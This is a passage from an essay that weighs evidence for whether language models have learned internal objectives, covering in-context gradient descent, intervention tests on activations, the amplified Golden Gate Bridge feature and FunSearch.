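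Real models also use softmax, which the derivation leaves out. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax may use a different version, kernel gradient descent. Other algorithms could also produce similar answers. *Context Collapse* mentions a formula that solves the regression directly, and Bayesian inference about which task the examples come from.

Even an exact match after one step would be weak evidence of a learned objective. The attention layer computes a weighted sum. It never calculates the error $L(w)$ or compares different values of $w$, so it probably does not search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

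An intervention on a deeper network could provide better evidence. Suppose researchers found the value of $w$ in the activations, and it went from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 over successive layers. They could then change the 1.5 to 3 and observe the later layers. A network that performed gradient descent would bring the value back towards 2, first to 2.5 and then to 2.25. A network that had only learned to add the usual corrections of 0.25 and 0.125 would move it further away, to 3.25 and then 3.375. Without the intervention, both networks would give the same answers.

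If a language model passed this test, it would have an internal process that reduces its error in fitting the examples in the current prompt. Fitting those examples also helps predict what comes next. This objective would change with each prompt, so it would not be a lasting goal.

### Observations that would indicate a goal

A structure that persisted despite raising the training loss would be hard to explain by its usefulness for prediction. Taste buds still work as they did when sugar was scarce, and Haiku's counter still responds to "@@" in prose, but these cases show only that a mechanism can fail in conditions that rarely or never arose while it was developing. Stronger evidence would be a structure that survived extensive further training on text where it kept raising the loss. Researchers would still have to check that it didn't share weights with something useful and that training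 had had enough time to remove it.

Another sign of a goal is that a system reaches the same result by different means when conditions change, such as when something blocks its usual approach. Reaching the same result repeatedly is not enough. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Anthropic strongly amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then brought up the bridge in conversations on any topic, and when someone asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it named the bridge. The artificially strong feature explains this apparent pursuit of the bridge without any search or plan.

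The same reasoning suggests a test for whether a model has the goal of producing full lines. When the next word does not fit, a model that only predicts line breaks will break the line. A model with that goal might instead choose a shorter synonym, or phrase the earlier part of the line differently so that the next word fits. If it kept doing this in styles where its training text has ragged lines, imitation would be a poor explanation.

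Researchers could also test whether a model's goal is to predict the next token. A system with that goal would have a reason to make its own text easy to predict, for example by starting a list of numbers that it could continue without error. To show this, researchers would need to find the model choosing a less probable token because it makes later tokens easier to predict, a choice that pretraining does not reward. Occasional repetition would not be enough, because repetition may simply be probable at each step.

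Goldstein and Levinstein propose a broader behavioural standard. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals best explains them. In 2024, they found models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence that they pursue goals. Reinforcement learning may make goal-directed behaviour more likely, because it rewards results that a model can reach in different ways.

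A deployed system can also search for good results when the network inside it does not. Lin describes FunSearch, which has discovered new mathematical constructions by combining a language model that proposes candidates with a program that evaluates them. The whole system optimises for the criterion used to choose among candidates, but researchers who looked only at the model's activations might not find that objective there.
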